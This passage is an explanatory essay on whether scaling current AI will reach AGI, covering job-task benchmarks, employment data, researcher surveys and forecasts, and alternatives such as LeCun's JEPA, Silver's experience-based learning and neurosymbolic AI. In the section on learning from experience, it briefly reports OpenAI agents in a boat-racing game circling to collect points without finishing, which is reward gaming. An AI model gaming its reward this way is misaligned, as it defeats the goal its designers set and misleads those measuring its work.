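OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals compared the AI's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. These figures are a year old, and models have improved a lot since.

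The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on whole freelance projects, gives a much lower figure, 16.1% by July 2026. In both tests, people compare AI's work with a professional's, so most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary documents, and usually ends in a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. Many of the freelance projects take much longer and require several files that fit together, such as drawings and a three-dimensional model of the same building. A mistake in one file can make the whole delivery useless to the client.

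An all-or-nothing score can also leave out a lot of useful work. An agent that did four-fifths of every project perfectly would have an automation rate of zero, even though a freelancer using it might finish much faster.

AI does not always take over the easiest parts of a job first. In its economic research, Anthropic considered what would remain of various occupations without the tasks that people already give to Claude. Travel agents would lose much of their complex planning and keep routine work such as buying tickets and collecting payments. Property managers would lose bookkeeping but still negotiate contracts. So AI could replace much of the thinking in a job that a person still holds, or it could leave the most demanding thinking to that person.

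Employment figures might show replacement that these tests miss. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, cited in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

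The report names AI as a possible cause but does not isolate its effect. AI is unlikely to explain the early part of the fall, which began a month after the release of GPT-4. That model could do only software tasks lasting a few minutes. Higher interest rates and a correction after heavy hiring during the pandemic are other plausible causes. AI may have contributed more since then, and employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work, whether or not it later did. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to compare firms or occupations that faced similar business conditions but used AI to different degrees.

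### Slow institutions or missing abilities

AI has changed ordinary work less than its abilities in research and mathematics might suggest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

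The evidence for a growing gap is mixed. The newest models do poorly on TASTE even though models of the same generation prove famous theorems, which fits the idea. OpenAI's breakdown of its own research fits less well. According to TechRadar, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis, but only 43% of work on research infrastructure, much of which a program can test. Infrastructure work may have gone worse because the code has to fit into a very large system in which small faults matter. Or the AI that classified the results may have rated a plausible summary as a success more readily than code that crashed, which would make open-ended work look better than it was. In TasteVal, hiding the score cut the multipliers of an older and a newer model by similar proportions, so that experiment showed a gap but no sign that it was growing.

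Why adoption is slow matters to the scaling debate. If institutions are the obstacle, firms could already use today's systems to replace more human thinking than they do, and neither larger models nor new methods would quickly increase adoption. Firms would first have to reorganise their work, settle who is liable for mistakes and learn what they can safely delegate. If the systems lack the necessary abilities, adoption has to wait for better systems. Dwarkesh Patel keeps hiring people for simple work with text, which supports the second explanation because a small business like his has few institutional obstacles.

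AI companies provide a rough way to separate how much missing abilities and institutional obstacles each limit AI's use, because few institutional obstacles remain there. Their staff get the newest models first. According to OpenAI, the median researcher in a survey of its staff would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. Agents there still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Missing or unreliable abilities must therefore explain a good part of what AI does not yet do, even in work that suits it. But other firms can buy models nearly as capable, so where they delegate far less of the same kind of work, the institution is more likely to be the reason than the model.

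## Researchers' opinions and the alternatives they are building

Many AI researchers doubt that current methods will lead to machines that match people, and some of the best known have left large companies to try other approaches. Researchers' opinions are informative partly because they know about failed experiments that were never published. But nearly everyone with a view on scaling has a career or a company that depends on the answer.

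### The AAAI survey

The most quoted poll comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society based in the United States. In March 2025, its panel on the future of AI research reported that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The poll had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth were students.

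Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If the share for AGI was in that range, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people. Those who chose the topic may also have felt more strongly about it than the rest.

The survey question tests only the strong claim that scaling alone is enough. A researcher should answer "unlikely" whether they expect AGI to come from a scaled language model plus one new idea for learning on the job, expect a scaled model to invent that idea, or think language models are useless for the purpose. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* therefore overstates the result. It also replaces "current AI approaches", which covers every method now in use, with large language models.

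The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. The mathematical proofs of 2026 and the near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 came later, so the answers are a poor guide to what the same people would say now. These later results don't show that the majority was wrong, because none of them amounts to AGI and developers added new methods along the way.

### How well experts have predicted AI

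Experts have recently underestimated AI on several questions whose answers are now known. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. About three years later, AI had solved two of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes and, with a mathematician, the Riemann hypothesis.

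Forecasts in a newer survey were closer but still too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) polls computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month. Its median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. People with low forecasts often argued that such problems needed conceptual breakthroughs that the current kind of AI can't make. The same argument is often made against scaling, and in this case it led to the less accurate forecasts.

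The same happened with programming. The panel's median forecast was that AI would solve 33% of the hardest problems in a coding test by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 solved 33% of the problems from one calendar quarter soon after the survey closed.

These mistaken predictions were all about work that a program or a proof checker can score, where AI has improved fastest. They are a reason to distrust experts who say AI cannot do a particular checkable task, but they are weaker evidence about editing, management or choosing what to research.

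In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median forecast was a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the medians gives overall chances of roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. These chances are much lower than Amodei's, but the dates don't show what the experts think is missing. One may expect a slow search for new ideas, another a shortage of electricity, and a third that AGI will cost too much to meet the definition.

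The wording of a question can also change the answer greatly. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. They gave the same odds for machines being able to do every occupation by 2116, about 70 years later. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The AAAI result may be more robust, since wording alone is unlikely to produce a three-to-one majority.

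### What researchers think drives progress

Assessing the middle reading requires a different question, about how much compute and research each contribute. AI Impacts, a research group, came close to asking it when it surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, a rate of 17%. Respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade if it had received less of one input. The group's *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the median answers.

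| Imagined change | Progress lost |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |
| Cost of computing falls 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |

Compute ranks as the most important input, but the comparison favours it because the hypothetical cut to compute was larger. If the cost of compute had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold, researchers would have had a quarter as much compute for the same money, whereas the hypothetical cut to the number of researchers was only a half. If each halving of researcher effort reduced progress by a quarter, two halvings would reduce it by about 44%. That is still below the 60% for compute, but the gap is much narrower than in the table.

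The answers also suggest that researchers think compute and algorithms depend on each other. If their gains simply added together, the losses from halving each gain would total at most 50%, but the medians total 110%. This makes sense if each input is much less useful without the other, as the transformer was at low levels of compute. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the questions. Grace and colleagues suspected this because so many people answered 0% or 100% when the 2023 survey repeated them. In that survey, compute again ranked first, and researcher effort and algorithms ranked last. But the estimates for all five inputs were fairly similar, which Grace and colleagues took as evidence against cheap computing being the dominant driver.

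In the 2019 survey *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 51.2% of participants thought unlimited compute would at least double the rate of progress, and nearly half expected less than a doubling. Someone who held the strong reading would have expected a much larger speedup. More recently, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes interviews with AI researchers who imagined having abundant AI labour. Most thought the time needed to run experiments, and therefore compute, would be the main constraint.

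### Sutskever's return to research

Ilya Sutskever helped start the current era of scaling. He co-created AlexNet, the 2012 network that showed how much a large neural network could improve image recognition, and later became OpenAI's chief scientist. He left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence.

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Transformer quotes him as saying that now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what AI can do. His main evidence was that models did extremely well on tests and then failed in practical use, which he attributed to poor generalisation. He suspected that reinforcement learning or the choice of training data might be part of the cause.

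Sutskever's division into ages is too simple, because between 2020 and 2025 researchers also found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, taught models to follow instructions, and developed reinforcement learning on checkable answers. But he is right that for several years a company could improve its models fairly predictably by enlarging them, and that this was easier to explain to investors than a search for unknown ideas.

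Sutskever's forecast about a hundredfold increase in compute remains untested, since the compute budgets of leading developers have grown about three- or fourfold a year. Within a year of the interview, AI improved enormously at mathematics with much less than a hundredfold increase, which a defender of scaling can count against him. Sutskever could answer that the rest of the improvement must have come from research.

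Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has disclosed almost nothing about its method, so there is no prototype to assess. It has raised $3 billion, enough to rent about 170,000 AI chips for a year at $2 an hour each, so it can afford the big computers he describes. His position is closer to the middle reading than to a rejection of scale.

### LeCun's design

For decades, Yann LeCun has argued for systems that learn how the world works by observing it. While still Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that larger language models alone would never reach human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025). He objects that errors compound in language models and that the models predict the wrong thing.

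A video generator has to predict pixels, including many that nobody could predict. If a car drives past a tree on a windy day, the car's path is fairly predictable but the movement of each leaf is not. A network that has to get every pixel right spends much of its capacity on leaves. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) instead predicts a summary of the scene. When the training material is video, it works roughly as follows:

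1. The training software hides part of a clip.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible part into lists of numbers that summarise it.
3. A slowly changing copy of the encoder does the same for the whole clip, including the hidden part.
4. A third network, the predictor, uses the numbers for the visible part to predict those for the hidden part.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to make the prediction more accurate.

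In symbols, training reduces the difference

|P(E(x)) − E′(y)|

where x is the visible part, y is the hidden part, E is the encoder, E′ is its slow copy and P is the predictor. Because the system never has to redraw the scene, the encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the car.

The model could also make its predictions perfect by producing the same numbers for every clip, but those numbers would carry no information about the clips. The slow copy of the encoder helps to prevent this. Training does not adjust the copy directly, so it cannot simply push both encoders toward the same constant output.

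Meta trained a version called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. To let it control a robot arm, Meta then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it what the arm's movements do. The robot receives a picture of the goal. The software uses the model to predict the summary that each of many sequences of movements would lead to, and chooses the sequence that ends closest to the summary of the goal. The robot makes the first movement, looks again and makes a new plan.

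The robot could pick up and move objects it had not seen before, in laboratories that were not in its training data. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80%. Learning this from 62 hours of robot data is impressive. The robot can use its world model to compare actions before taking one, and the New York taxi transformer lacked a model of this kind. But the tasks were short and physical. LeCun's supporters hope that such a model could also break a goal like entering a new market into steps, and those steps into smaller ones. Transformer reports that this kind of planning is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

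The design would also need scaling. Compared with its predecessor, V-JEPA 2 used about ten times as many videos and a network more than three times as large, and Meta credited part of the improvement to these changes. Its networks are transformers too, so LeCun mainly rejects predicting words or pixels. The case against predicting pixels is stronger, because people already leave out detail when they write. The sentence "the car passed the tree", for example, doesn't describe the leaves.

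Other companies are building world models that do generate pixels. Google's Genie 3 creates scenes that an AI agent can explore for a few minutes, though the agent can do little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, says that such systems, including its own, show "what a viewer would see, not what is". Oliver Cameron, head of a third company, Odyssey, compared today's world models to GPT-2.

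If that comparison is right, the next advance will take far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary activities. Start-ups already pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. A thousand people filming for eight hours a day would need about four months to record a million hours. At $20 an hour, that would cost $20 million, which a company with a billion dollars could afford. But the videos would need to show many different activities, because a model trained on a million hours of laundry would learn little about anything else.

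### Learning from experience alone

Rich Sutton and his former student David Silver think machines should learn mainly from their own actions and what follows from them. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a rule for this called temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things are likely to turn out from each situation s, and after every step it makes the correction

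V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the new situation, r is any reward the step produced, γ sets how much later rewards count, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a player estimates a 50% chance of winning, makes a move, and now estimates 70%. With no immediate reward, γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position rises to 52%. The player can learn before the game ends and without examples from a teacher. Neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system works in much the same way.

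Language models also go through reinforcement learning, but only after pretraining on human text. Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026, cites AlphaZero as a precedent for learning without human examples. In 2017 this single algorithm, given only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), learned to beat the strongest specialised programs at each game. AlphaZero showed that a machine can exceed human ability in a demanding field without imitating people.

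However, AlphaZero did not learn as efficiently as people do. To learn chess, it played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate them. A person who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 219,000, so AlphaZero used about 200 lifetimes of games. It removed the need for human data by using much more compute, as the bitter lesson would suggest.

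Games suit this method unusually well. The rules provide a perfect simulation that runs in a fraction of a second. Every game has a clear result, and the program can play a copy of itself, which is always an opponent of the right strength. A disastrous move does no harm. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, made a similar point when he said AlphaZero worked in a "closed system", according to *Artificial general intelligence is a Rorschach Test*. If a program had to learn from three-month business projects, 44 million of them one after another would take 11 million years. A simulator could shorten that, but only if somebody could build one that simulated customers and competitors realistically.

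Rewards are also harder to define outside games that people play to win. Even in a boat-racing game, OpenAI's early agents learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race. Adam Marblestone thinks this problem is worse for systems that learn only from experience than for language models, because language models pick up roughly normal human values from their training text.

In April 2026 Silver raised more than $1 billion for his company, Ineffable Intelligence. It has no product and probably won't have one for a long time. Silver is betting that AlphaZero's way of learning will work in other fields, even though what it learned about chess would not help it predict how a protein folds. Testing this would take a large number of environments and a lot of compute. Silver disagrees with current developers about where the data should come from, but his approach depends on scaling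 at least as much as theirs does.

### Combining networks with symbols

A third group wants to bring back some of the explicit rules and symbols that neural networks displaced. For example, a network trained on many multiplication problems may give a plausible but wrong answer for two very long numbers, while a program that contains the rule for multiplying will be right at any length. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with such programs, usually by using a language model to interpret the problem and a symbolic program to do the exact reasoning.

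Support for symbolic techniques is broader than one would expect from their funding. Of those who answered the reasoning questions in the AAAI survey, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, and a quarter put the share at 75% or more. Gary Marcus has long argued that symbolic techniques are needed, and he credits code interpreters and automatic verification with much of the recent progress.

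Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who co-founded Unreasonable Labs, has a different reason for doubting that scaling is enough. He compares a language model to a very dense net. More data and parameters make the holes smaller, he told Transformer, "but it's still a net". Cao believes people think with a network of concepts that they keep revising, and that this is how they arrived at ideas such as number and entropy. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so he thinks it can recombine what it has learned but cannot create a truly new concept by itself. He wants to attach a symbolic structure to the model that can keep changing.

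The company's early demonstration does not show this. An engineer asked its system to design a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it suggested a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had been publishing research on such lattices for decades, so either system could have found the idea in existing work.

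Neurosymbolic AI has already succeeded at the largest scale if the term includes language models that use a proof checker or write their own programs. In that case, Marcus deserves some credit for saying early on that networks would need such help. But GPT-6 Astra wrote its own rules for the ARC-AGI-3 games and its own maze solver, and nobody had built those concepts in. In competition mathematics, general language models overtook DeepMind's specialised formal systems within a year. Current systems seem to gain a lot from symbolic tools, but there is much less evidence that researchers must design symbols into the model itself.

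Symbolic methods need compute too. If a proof takes 20 steps and each step offers ten choices, there are 10²⁰ possible paths. A program can search that many only if it can estimate which ones are promising, and the best tools available for this are large neural networks.

### Money and motives

Investors have put considerable sums into these alternatives. The amounts below come mostly from Transformer.

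| Company | Approach | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Sutskever) | Undisclosed | $3 billion |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | Predicting abstract states | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | Learning from experience | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs (Li) | World models | $1 billion |
| Odyssey (Cameron) | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs (Cao) | Neurosymbolic AI | $13.5 million |

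This adds up to at least $6.3 billion, less than Anthropic alone spent on computing capacity in 2025. But comparing budgets exaggerates the difference in confidence, because language model developers spend much of their money on serving paying customers, and the start-ups have hardly any customers to serve.

A large investment can make sense even when the investor expects the company to fail. If an investor thinks a start-up has a 5% chance of becoming worth 50 times the price and will otherwise fail completely, the expected return is 2.5 times the stake, even though failure is 19 times as likely as success. Fashion also affects investment. Alexandre LeBrun, who runs AMI Labs, predicted in March 2026 that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding".

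The people giving these opinions also have a stake in the answer. Company leaders who say AGI is near help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into chips and power. Founders of companies building alternatives need investors to believe that current systems lack something and that the founders know what it is. Academics can rarely afford to train leading models, so they would have more influence if progress depended more on ideas than on compute. AAAI itself asks whether academics need much larger compute budgets or whether scale will start to matter less. Francesca Rossi, who led its panel, works for IBM, which makes none of the leading large models. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, she says that researchers need to "focus on how intelligence works".

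None of this makes anyone wrong, but it affects how much we can learn from their statements. LeCun held his view for years while working for a company that was investing heavily in language models, so his new company cannot be the reason for it. Sutskever's doubts are harder to judge because they depart from the approach that made him famous but also suit his company, which cannot outspend OpenAI. The most informative opinions probably come from people at leading developers who say their own systems lack something, as Hassabis and Altman have in different ways.

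OpenAI also recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper who had been working at Google DeepMind, to study new architectures. Hiring him shows that OpenAI considers a better design plausible enough to look for, but his salary is a small expense for the company, so the hire is only weak evidence that OpenAI thinks the transformer is nearly exhausted. If Shazeer or one of the start-ups finds a better design, OpenAI will have far more chips to train it on than any of the start-ups will.
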